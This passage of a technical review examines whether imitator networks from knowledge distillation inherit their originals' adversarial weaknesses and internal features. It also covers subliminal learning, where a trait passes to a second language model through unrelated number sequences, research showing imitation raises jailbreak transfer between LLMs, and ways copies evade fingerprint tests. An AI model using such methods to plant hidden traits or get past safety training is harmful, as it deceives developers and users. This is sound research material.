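A small excess might mean that imitation carries over few of the original's weaknesses, or that the imitator never matched the original very well. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a poor match is common even when the two networks have the same architecture. On MNIST, a small network called LeNet-5 trained to copy another LeNet-5 agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 trained to copy another ResNet-56 agreed with it on less than 80%, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training set.

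Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline, because accuracy alone can produce it. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The researchers therefore trained a second imitator in the same way from a different original. It often agreed with the first original nearly as much as the first imitator did. The second imitator is a better control than a network trained on labels, because the two imitators differ only in which model they copied, but Stanton and colleagues didn't use it to measure adversarial transfer.

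Having too few or badly chosen training images explained only a small part of the disagreement between imitators and their originals. A ResNet-20 imitator disagreed with its original even on the images it had trained to match, where agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, because the imitator could have ended up with the original's own weights, but training did not achieve it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement always fell short of 100%, though on small datasets the imitators that agreed more with the original gained more accuracy from copying it.

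*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared imitators with two controls across images, audio and text. One was an independent model that started from the same weights as the original but saw the training data in a different order. The other was distilled from a fake original that gave every class the same probability, and so conveyed nothing about the real one. Imitators often resembled their original only marginally more than the controls did. The fake original frequently produced the biggest gains in accuracy, so an accurate imitator hasn't necessarily learned much from its original.

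Where imitation had a clear effect, agreement rose more on inputs the original got wrong than on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety problem, because copying can pass on errors disproportionately. Some of the asymmetry may arise because agreement on correct answers has less room to rise. If an independent model already shares 95% of the original's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, copying can add at most 5 points to the first figure but 70 to the second. Either way, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, and researchers can induce mistakes on demand with adversarial examples.

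### What the original reveals

The linear example suggests that an imitator should inherit more from the original when it trains on probabilities than when it trains on labels. The BERT experiments by He's group are consistent with this, since withholding the probabilities reduced transfer.

Engineers often soften the probabilities the imitator learns from by dividing the original's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% at temperature 4. Softening directs more of the training towards the less likely labels. In Stanton's experiments, which used only the original's outputs, a temperature of 4 improved agreement. Mason-Williams and colleagues, who mixed those outputs with the correct labels, found that higher temperatures significantly reduced agreement.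 This difference may explain the conflicting results, but neither group tested that.

*Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 to imitate two originals, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, on CIFAR-10. It then built PGD examples on the imitator and tested them on GoogLeNet, which the imitator had never copied. When the imitator switched between originals every four passes through the data, GoogLeNet misclassified 95% of the imitator's examples, compared with 93% and 91% of those built on the two originals separately and 96% of those from a combined attack on both. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowered the rate for the imitator's examples from 95% to 85%.

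This shows only that a lower temperature made the imitator a better source of attacks on GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the originals. It isn't evidence of a more faithful copy, because a training choice that raises transfer to every model will raise transfer to the original too, without making the imitator any more like it. The experiment also had no ResNet-18 trained without the two originals, so we can't tell whether distillation helped at all. With a baseline of 95%, even a perfect copy could show an excess of only 5 points. The attacks were strong, with a typical pixel change of about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, and weaker ones would have left more room to detect an effect of copying.

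### Differences in architecture

Imitation made almost no difference when a convolutional ResNet-18 copied a vision transformer. In the last row of Ojha's ImageNet results, the excess runs from −0.4 to 1.5 points. The researchers suspect that the two architectures have biases too different for current distillation methods to overcome. In a related test, distillation made the internal activations of two ResNets more alike, but it barely did so for a ResNet-18 and the transformer it copied.

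A weak training signal is an unlikely explanation. For output matching, the researchers gave the transformer's probabilities a weight of 0.2 in the training loss. When another ResNet-18 copied VGG-19, they gave VGG-19's probabilities a weight of only 0.1, and that imitator still showed an excess of 6.8 points.

The choice of attack might partly explain why the test found no extra transfer from imitation. In the comparison by Wang's group, iterative FGSM transferred poorly between ResNet-50 and ViT, while other attacks on the same networks succeeded most of the time. An attack that exploits quirks of a transformer may have nothing to act on in a convolutional network, whether or not that network was trained to copy the transformer. Until someone repeats the test with a stronger attack, the result could reflect a limit of iterative FGSM or a limit of distillation. In either case, copying a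 model into a very different architecture might leave no trace in this kind of test.

### Starting weights

Stanton and colleagues tested whether an imitator resembles its original more when both start training from the same random weights, using ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100. Imitators that started from the original's initial weights agreed with it on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for imitators that started from unrelated ones. Sharing initial weights made the imitators' activations slightly more like the original's but brought their outputs no closer.

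Starting an imitator close enough to the original's final weights greatly increased agreement between the two. Each imitator began training from a blend of the original's final weights and random weights. When the final weights made up 25% of the blend or less, the trained imitator still disagreed with the original on many inputs. At 37.5%, agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%.

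Imitators of language models often begin close to their original because developers build both by fine-tuning the same released model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect in this situation that they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers produce the effect. They give a language model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it generate unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on that text may show the same trait, most consistently when both derive from the same model.

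Cloud's group explained the effect by the shared starting point, and a short calculation shows why it matters. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let training change the original's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the original's output then changes by about JΔ, where J holds the rates at which the outputs change with each weight. If the imitator takes one small training step towards the original's output, with step size η, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this move along Δ has the same sign as

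Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This quantity can't be negative, so the step never moves the imitator away from the original, whatever the input. Numbers or noise can therefore transmit changes that affect answers about animals. If the imitator starts from different weights, its J differs and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud's group also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier. Besides its ten ordinary outputs, the network had three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The imitator was trained only on those three. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that its training included no real digits, no labels and none of the original's scores for the ten digits. It learned only through the layers that the two sets of outputs share. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the imitator classified over 50% of real digits correctly, compared with about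 10% for guessing.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because both models need the same internal structures linking a bias to the numbers it produces. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect in models without a shared start. They fine-tuned small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families to prefer a particular animal, then trained imitators on filtered number sequences those models generated. They trained control imitators on numbers from the same models before fine-tuning. The table shows how often an imitator gave the animal a higher probability than every control, with the median increase among those imitators in brackets.

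| What the two models shared before fine-tuning | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% (35.3 points) | 86% (9.6 points) |
| Initial random weights only | 47% (6.0 points) | 37% (2.1 points) |
| Order of training data (Pythia) or training corpus (OLMo) only | 16% (1.9 points) | 48% (3.4 points) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8 points) | 37% (2.5 points) |

The effect doesn't require a shared start, but it is much stronger with one. The calculation assumes that both models start from the same θ₀, which is true only in the first row. The models in the second row had the same random weights before their main training but had diverged by the time the imitator began to learn, so their result doesn't contradict the calculation. Among models that had diverged, sharing the initial random weights helped in Pythia but apparently not in OLMo.

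When the imitators learned from the original's probabilities for each next word, preferences passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. But those probabilities include the names of animals, so they could reveal the original's preference directly. Tang and colleagues tested this with a version of the method that used only the original's ten most likely next words. After they removed animal names from the training signal, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from a Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished. The transfer that remained between copies fits the explanation based on shared weights better, though related words may have carried some of it.

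Tang and colleagues measured preferences rather than adversarial examples, so we can't safely infer an excess transfer rate from their results. But if vulnerabilities spread the way preferences do, an imitator that begins from the original's pretrained weights could inherit more of them than Ojha's imitators did. As with the BERT classifiers, the baseline for such an imitator must start from the same weights, or the comparison will count similarities that existed before copying as effects of it.

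### From the imitator back to the original

*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) proves that repeatedly distilling the original into an imitator and attacking the imitator will eventually produce an example that fools the original. The theorem assumes that the imitator can keep matching the original on a growing set of training inputs, that the difference between their outputs changes at a limited rate near the attacked image, and that every round finds a new adversarial example for the imitator close to that image. Because these examples all lie in a small region, a new one will eventually land very close to an earlier one that failed. The imitator has already learned the original's output for that earlier example, so the two models respond almost identically to the new one. The result concerns only this small neighbourhood, so an attack could transfer from an imitator that resembles the original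 nowhere else. It also sets no useful limit on the number of rounds.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, measured transfer in this direction for originals made robust by adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 imitators on CIFAR-10 using the original's outputs and adversarially altered images, aiming to pass on its robustness. They count an example as transferring if the original's output on it is at least as close to its output under an attack built on the original itself as to its output on the clean image, whether or not the original mislabels the example. The four originals in the table are all wide versions of ResNet.

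| Original | Original's accuracy under attack | Share of imitator's examples that transferred | Imitator's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 98.1% | 52.2% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 19.9% | 44.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 14.9% | 41.1% |

The four ResNet-18 imitators share an architecture and training method, yet their transfer rates range from 15% to 98%. The original's robustness doesn't fully explain this, because the second and fourth originals have almost the same accuracy under attack. Lee and Chung found that the originals with low transfer stayed very confident on the imitator's adversarial examples, so their outputs hardly changed. When they gave more weight to training images on which the original was less certain, transfer to the WRN-94-16 rose from 19.9% to 32.6%.

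There was no independent ResNet-18 for comparison, so we don't know how much imitation added in any of the four cases. The 14.9% transfer rate could be stronger evidence of copying than the 98.1% rate, depending on how often an independent model's examples transfer to each original.

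## Do transferred examples disturb the same internal features in both models?

A transfer rate measures how often adversarial examples produce wrong labels, so it can't show what those examples change inside either network. Researchers have to record the receiving network's activations to find out, and they need a comparison that works even when the two networks represent the same features in different neurons.

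### Making two images match inside a network

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared the features of two networks without having to match their neurons. They altered one photograph, say of a dog, until the activations in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the last one before the final scores, were nearly the same as for another photograph, say of a teapot. No pixel value changed by more than 16/255, so the picture still looked like a dog. They then gave the altered dog and the teapot to a second network and measured the cosine between its activations for the two. If the second network relies on the same features, those activations should also be similar, whichever neurons hold the features.

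This test can detect differences that no transfer rate could. Take the two small networks that both compute the larger of x and y but use different hidden neurons:

| Input | Hidden activations in network A | Hidden activations in network B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 5 | 0, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 |
| x = 5, y = 5 | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 |

Although A and B share every adversarial example, the two inputs produce identical activations in A and perpendicular activations in B.

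Springer and colleagues used ten versions of ResNet-50 as sources. One was trained normally, and the other nine were adversarially trained, each against changes up to a set Euclidean length, from 0.01 to 5. The smallest of these limits are very mild. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 16/255 gives a change of length about 24, over 200 times the limit for the version trained at 0.1. The researchers took ten target photographs and 990 starting photographs, all from different ImageNet classes, and made 9,900 matched pairs with each source.

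They also ran an ordinary targeted attack on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The table gives both sets of results for seven of the receiving networks. CLIP is a transformer, like ViT, but it was trained on images paired with captions. None of the receiving networks was trained to copy the ResNet-50.

| Receiving network | Targeted transfer, standard source | Targeted transfer, source trained at 0.1 | Targeted transfer, source trained at 1 | Cosine, standard source | Cosine, source trained at 0.1 | Cosine, source trained at 1 |
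|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.437 |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
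| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 |

EfficientNetB4 is the clearest example of wrong labels transferring when internal similarity mostly does not. Adversarial examples made with the standard source caused it to give the chosen wrong label for 39.6% of the photographs, but pairs that matched in the source had an average cosine similarity of only 0.085 in EfficientNetB4. Springer and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can transfer between standard networks because a few easily disturbed features overlap, even if most features don't.

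However, the label attack has an easier goal. It only has to raise one score above the others, while the matching attack has to reproduce about two thousand activations at once. The label attack would therefore probably transfer better even between networks that share many features.

Replacing the standard source with a slightly robust one, trained at 0.1, raised both targeted transfer and the cosine in all ten networks for which the study reports both. Going from 0.1 to 1 then lowered both in the eight convolutional networks and raised both in ViT and CLIP. The two measures therefore rose and fell together within each receiving network, where only the source changed. This is the best evidence in the study that transferred labels and transferred features are related.

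Springer and colleagues suggest that adversarial training with a small budget leaves a network relying on features that many other networks also use. A larger budget makes it ignore faint patterns that standard networks depend on, so attacks built on it don't alter those patterns. Alternatively, the matching attack may make less progress in a network trained to resist it, which would also lower the cosine in other networks.

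Springer's group also argue that when a targeted attack transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. The inference about similar information is reasonable, but networks A and B show that the steps inside can still differ. The targeted transfer rate also depends on the loss the attacker optimises. Springer's group used a loss based directly on the chosen label's score. When they switched to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, transfer from the standard source to Xception fell from 45.9% to 10.4% with the same two networks.

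### How to read the cosines

CLIP has one of the higher cosines for the standard source, 0.529, but gave the chosen wrong label only 0.4% of the time. EfficientNetB4 has a far lower cosine, but its transfer rate is about a hundred times CLIP's. Across the ten receiving networks, the correlation between the cosine and targeted transfer from the standard source is about 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few networks.

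A cosine of 0.529 doesn't mean the same thing in every network. Suppose a network has the activations (3, 1, 0) for one photograph and (3, 0, 1) for another. The cosine between them is 0.9, mostly because the first activation is large for both. If that activation is large for every photograph, it carries no information about what any of them shows. Subtracting the average of the two sets of activations leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1. Some of CLIP's 0.529 could also come from activations that are large for every photograph.

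The obvious remedy is to measure the cosine between the target and the starting photograph before the attack, then see how much the attack raises it. Springer and colleagues don't give that baseline, but their other results put an upper limit on it. With the source trained at 5, the average cosine was 0.584 in DenseNet121 and 0.271 in NASNetLarge. If the attacks don't push activations away from the target on average, the average cosine before the attack can't have been higher than these values. The standard source must then have raised the average by at least 0.088 in DenseNet121 and 0.085 in NASNetLarge. For CLIP, the standard source gave the lowest cosine of any source, 0.529, so its attack may have barely moved CLIP's activations towards the target.

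A low cosine is easier to interpret. A cosine of 0.085 means that the altered photographs are still very unlike their targets inside EfficientNetB4, whatever the baseline was. The alterations may have changed many of the model's activations, but they did not make them match the target's.

The contrast between standard and slightly robust sources is also weaker on CIFAR-10. In VGG16, the standard source already gave a cosine of 0.736, and no robust source raised it above 0.749. In ViT, the cosine rose from 0.269 to 0.375 with a source trained at 0.03, then fell to 0.134 with one trained at 1. The evidence that standard networks share few features therefore comes mainly from ImageNet.

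### The same mistake or a different one

Researchers who can't record activations can still compare the wrong labels the two networks choose. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) sorted transfer attacks by whether the receiving network kept the correct label, made the same mistake as the source, or made a different one. They counted only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the source afterwards.

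They compared networks with varying degrees of relatedness on three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (larger photographs). Some pairs had different architectures, while others shared an architecture and sometimes also their initial weights. They also used earlier versions of the source network, saved partway through its training, as receiving networks.

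Most of the transferred examples caused the same mistake in both networks, and the rate of shared mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate. Shared mistakes were also more common when the two networks' decision boundaries were closer together along the direction of attack. But even closely related networks often chose different wrong labels. On STL-10, about 20% of the targeted one-step examples that fooled the source caused a different mistake in a network with the same architecture and initial weights. Larger changes to the image increased the rate of shared mistakes but didn't reduce the rate of different ones.

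In one experiment, Waseda's group used PGD to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing the perturbations on either a ResNet-18 alone or the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together. They then tested the perturbed images on VGG-16.

| Attack built on | Images that fooled ResNet-18 | VGG-16 stayed correct | VGG-16 made a different mistake | VGG-16 made the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
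| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

When the attack used only the ResNet-18, the two networks chose the same wrong label in 63% of the cases where both erred. If VGG-16 had picked at random among the nine wrong labels, the figure would have been about 11%. Attacking two networks together raised the rate from 63% to 80%, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to such an attack having to use features common to both. They also report that the networks chose different wrong labels less often. The number of these cases fell from 250 to 216, but the joint attack also fooled the ResNet-18 on far fewer images. As a share of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, these cases rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

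They explain why networks make different mistakes on the same altered image by extending the account of non-robust features. An altered cat image might contain some faint patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. A network classifies it as a dog if it gives more weight to the dog patterns, and as a frog if it gives more weight to the frog patterns.

To test this, they altered images so that two networks each gave the same image a different wrong label, both chosen at random. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, this worked for more than 90% of images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, as Ilyas's group had done, once with the first network's wrong labels and once with the second's. If the images contained useful patterns for both labels, training on either set of labels should teach a new network to recognise ordinary photographs.

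New networks trained on the adversarial images mostly learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. When the images had fooled two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights, networks trained with either model's labels reached between 50.1% and 59.2% accuracy. Results were less consistent when the images had fooled a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. With VGG-16's labels, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. Waseda and colleagues count this as above chance, but it looks more like a failure to learn. Perhaps the patterns that fooled VGG-16 were ones a ResNet-18 doesn't readily use, or perhaps that training run went wrong.

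The mistake a network makes is only indirect evidence about its features. Suppose the source network scores an image 2.1 for "dog" and 2.0 for "frog", while the receiving network scores it 2.0 and 2.1. They make different mistakes even though their scores are almost identical.

Failed transfer doesn't prove much about internals either. When Waseda's group used two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the source, the examples hardly transferred. They failed even on an earlier version of the source network, taken after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data. That version presumably had nearly the same features as the finished network, so the examples probably failed because they barely crossed the source's decision boundary.

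### Do robust networks have the same features?

Many features appear together in ordinary photographs, such as eyes and ears, or wings and cockpits (Jones, 2022, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*). Suppose one network recognises cats by their eyes and another by their ears. Both will respond strongly to photographs of whole cats, so a score that compares their activations will rate them as similar.

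Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, separated such features with a method called image inversion. Like Springer's matching attack, it adjusts one photograph until a network's activations match those for a target photograph, which should add only the features that the network uses. Suppose the target shows a cat, and the first network uses eyes while the second uses ears. The adjusted image gains eyes but not ears, so the second network doesn't respond to it as it does to a cat.

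On these images, standard networks with different architectures were much less alike than the usual scores had suggested. Adversarially trained networks were much more alike. According to Jones, making an architecture more robust made it more similar to every other architecture, robust or not. Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks trained for the same task learn similar internal features whatever their architecture.

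*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this with more datasets and four ways of comparing activations. The results held up on inverted images, where networks became more alike as robustness increased on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. On ordinary images, all four scores rose with robustness for the full ImageNet, but only one did so reliably on the two smaller datasets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) earlier tested whether images with similar representations in one CIFAR-10 network also have similar representations in another. By that measure, adversarial training also made ResNets and VGG networks more similar.

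Klabunde's group also compared the networks' answers on ordinary images and found the opposite trend, with more robust networks choosing the same label less often. Accuracy probably explains some of this, because robust networks make more errors and their errors can differ. But even within one group, the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four scores rated activations as more alike on images where two networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. On the fourth score, the difference was less than one of the ten nearest neighbours it compares.

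Two networks can have the same features and still disagree if their final layers weigh those features differently. Suppose both have an activation of 0.6 for "dog-like" and 0.5 for "wolf-like". If the first network outputs "dog" whenever the dog activation is larger, it will output "dog" here. If the second outputs "dog" only when the dog activation is at least 1.5 times the wolf activation, it will output "wolf".

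To find out whether the final layer caused the disagreement, Klabunde and colleagues replaced it in the robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the existing activations. The new versions were less accurate on ordinary photographs but agreed with each other more often than the originals had, except in pairs that included a weak ResNet-18. They also agreed more often than standard networks did. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the final layer, while the activations beneath it were similar.

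An imitator could likewise learn its original's features but weight them differently. Adversarial examples that fall just past one network's decision boundary might then fail on the other, and the low transfer rate would make the two networks look less alike inside than they are.

### Using transfer as a similarity score

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer into a single score for any pair of networks, called Similarity by Attack Transferability, or SAT. They take the images that both networks classify correctly and build an adversarial example of each one on each network. If r₁ is the share of examples built on A that fool B, and r₂ is the share built on B that fool A, then

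SAT(A, B) = log max{c, 100 × (r₁ + r₂)/2}

where c is a small positive number that prevents the score from becoming minus infinity when nothing transfers. The score reaches log 100 when every example transfers both ways. Examples that failed to fool their source stay in the count.

Averaging the two directions makes SAT symmetric but can hide a large difference between them. If 90% of examples transfer one way and 10% the other, the pair gets the same score as one with 50% both ways. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, an earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, found that adversarial examples built on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred better than those built on the other networks, for every attack method used. A network like that would get a higher SAT with nearly every partner without being more like any of them.

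Hwang's group applied the score to 69 ImageNet networks, using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 images. They chose networks with accuracies between 79% and 83% so that differences in accuracy would have little effect. They described each network by 13 design choices and trained a model to predict the SAT between two networks from the choices that differed. They ranked the choices by shuffling each one in turn and measuring how much the predictions changed.

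The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the activation function, the normalisation method or the use of attention. Grouping the networks by SAT gave ten clusters that mostly followed these design choices. One contained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and several closely related networks. Another contained ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and transformers such as Swin-T. Most networks in that cluster have a first layer that cuts the image into patches of four by four pixels.

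When two networks took images of different sizes, Hwang's group resized the adversarial image before testing it on the second network. The 2018 comparison had found that resizing alone can greatly reduce transfer, so some pairs may have scored lower because resizing weakened the attack, not because the networks were less similar.

Hwang and colleagues present SAT as an estimate of how far apart two networks' decision boundaries are near real images. They report that scores from PGD correlate highly with scores from other attacks, including ones designed to transfer well. So although the choice of attack can change a transfer rate enormously, it may have much less effect on which pairs score as most alike. If SAT works as intended, it compares the networks' input-output maps near the data. The clusters suggest that similar designs lead to similar maps there. Similar designs may well lead to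 similar internals too, but SAT doesn't measure internals. The study also left out networks trained by distillation, so it doesn't show how an imitator would score against its original.

### Does transfer follow similar activations?

If transfer reveals similar internals, it should be higher between networks whose activations are more alike. Testing this requires a similarity score based on activations alone. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pairs of images with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other, without comparing the networks' neurons directly.

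To calculate the linear version, a researcher gives the same images to both networks and subtracts each activation's average, which removes the kind of constant activation that can inflate a cosine. For images i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of their activations in the first network and Lᵢⱼ the dot product in the second. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. This is the cosine between the two tables of dot products, and it can't be negative. Rotating one network's activations or reordering its neurons leaves every dot product unchanged, so the score stays the same. It would therefore rate the rotated networks in Gupta's proof as identical, even though attacks on one network's activations fail on the other.

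Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared CKA with transfer across 20 convolutional networks and found no consistent correlation. Attacks built on AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets showed signs of a correlation, but those built on ResNets or RegNets showed none. No single attack gave a correlation across all the networks. A second similarity score, which compared only layers at similar depths, did no better.

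This is weak evidence that transfer and internal similarity are unrelated, because neither measure varied much. The researchers averaged CKA over pairs of layers throughout the two networks, and every pair of networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57. This average mixes sensible comparisons with comparisons between early and late layers, so the score might barely rise even if two networks had nearly identical penultimate layers.

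There are also problems with the transfer rates. In ten of the 14 attack settings, the average rate was between 89% and 94%, higher than the 87% average success rate on the networks the examples were made for. Targeted PGD transferred 75% of the time, compared with 46% for untargeted PGD, even though a targeted attack has to meet a stricter condition. Two of the attacks with rates above 90% hardly transferred in Waseda's experiments. Many of the errors attributed to transfer may have had another cause, such as how the researchers prepared the images or counted successes.

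Klause and Bunzel found that a decision tree could predict some transfer rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For targeted black-box attacks, which don't use the source's gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. But these rates varied very little, and the number of layers is nearly enough to identify a network, so the tree could have learned how easy each network was to fool without using the similarity scores. When the researchers combined all the untargeted attacks, only 3.6% of predictions were within one percentage point, and the tree did worse overall than guessing the average rate every time.

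### Language models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a clearer relationship among 20 openly available language models. They studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. To compare two models' internals, they recorded both models' activations for 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Like CKA, this score doesn't depend on which neurons hold which features.

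For each pair of models, the researchers tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. It predicted success well for every highly similar pair, but also for some pairs with low similarity, so strong transfer didn't imply similar internals. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Similar models may also have come from the same developer and learned from much the same data, which could make their answers alike for reasons other than similar internals.

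Angell's group then tried to change the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different developers, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, without showing it any of the other's answers to harmful ones. Imitation made the two models' activations more alike, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator became more effective against the original. This is excess transfer, because the comparison is with the same model before it began to imitate.

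The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) concludes that greater internal similarity causes more transfer. The experiment supports the claim that imitation causes more transfer. But imitation trains a model to produce the original's outputs, so it makes the two models' outputs more similar as well as their activations. The extra transfer could come from the more similar outputs, and the change in activations could be a side effect of the same training.

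## What test would tell an imitator from an independent model, and can it be deceived?

Ordinary adversarial examples are an imprecise test for copying, because those that fool an imitator often fool independent models too. A tester can search for better examples. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) calls an adversarial example conferrable if the original's imitators give it the same wrong label as the original but independent models don't.

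### Examples that only imitators share

For an altered image and a chosen wrong label, let S be the share of imitators that give that label and R the share of independent models that do. Then

conferrability = S × (1 − R)

An example that gets the label from 90% of imitators and 20% of independent models scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. An example that fools every model scores 0, and so does one that fools only the original.

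To calculate the score, the tester needs a sample of imitators and a sample of independent models. Lukas and colleagues used a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 as the original, then trained 18 imitators on its labels and 18 independent models on the correct labels, all with the original's architecture. S and R can't guide a gradient search because they jump whenever a model switches label, so the researchers used each group's average outputs instead. They searched for images on which the two averages differ, the original changes its answer, and the imitators agree with the original. For the final test set, they kept only examples that scored at least 0.95 on the 36 models.

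The examples worked less well on new models. With ε = 0.01, five new imitators gave the original's wrong label 85% of the time and five new independent models 42% of the time, for a conferrability of 0.49. With ε = 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%, and conferrability fell to 0.24. A small ε is therefore better for detecting copying, even though a large one is better for fooling models.

The 42% rate for independent models is high, given that guessing among ten classes would match 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues found that their examples often cause a dog to be labelled a cat or a car to be labelled a truck. Any classifier that errs on such an image is likely to make the same mistake.

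In the test, a suspect model labels 100 of these examples and counts as an imitator if its agreement with the original reaches a cut-off, which is 75% for ε = 0.025. Each of ten new imitators scored higher than any of ten new independent models. An earlier method called IPGuard, which uses images near the original's decision boundary, ranked an imitator above an independent model in only 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But with only ten independent models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit), even if a cut-off fixed in advance had cleared all ten.

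The researchers repeated the test on 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small pictures, using ε = 0.15 and another ResNet20 as the original. The table shows the share of examples on which each model gave the same wrong label as the original.

| Architecture | Imitator | Independent model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% | 50 points |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
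| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 points |

Only 15 points separate the lowest imitator from the highest independent model, but every imitator scores at least 36 points higher than the independent model of its own architecture. These differences are much larger than the excess transfer of 4 to 17 points that Ojha's group found between convolutional networks on ImageNet using ordinary attacks. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the choice of examples probably explains much of the gap. Because the search targets examples on which imitators and independent models differ most, a high match rate is evidence of copying but doesn't measure how much two models have in common overall.

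Some copies evaded the test. An imitator adversarially trained on the original's labels matched only 15% of the CIFAR-10 examples at ε = 0.025, while independent models matched more than half. By this test, the copy looked less like the original than models that had never queried it. It evaded detection without losing accuracy on clean images, scoring 89.75% to the original's 89.30%.

An imitator that started from a network pretrained on ImageNet32 also escaped detection when it then learned from CIFAR-10 images, but not when it learned from CINIC, a related collection. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network needed too few updates to pick up the original's weaknesses, since it exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the CIFAR-10 data. Replacing some of the original's answers with correct labels also weakened the test, but it still worked when half were replaced.

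### Comparing how far the outputs move

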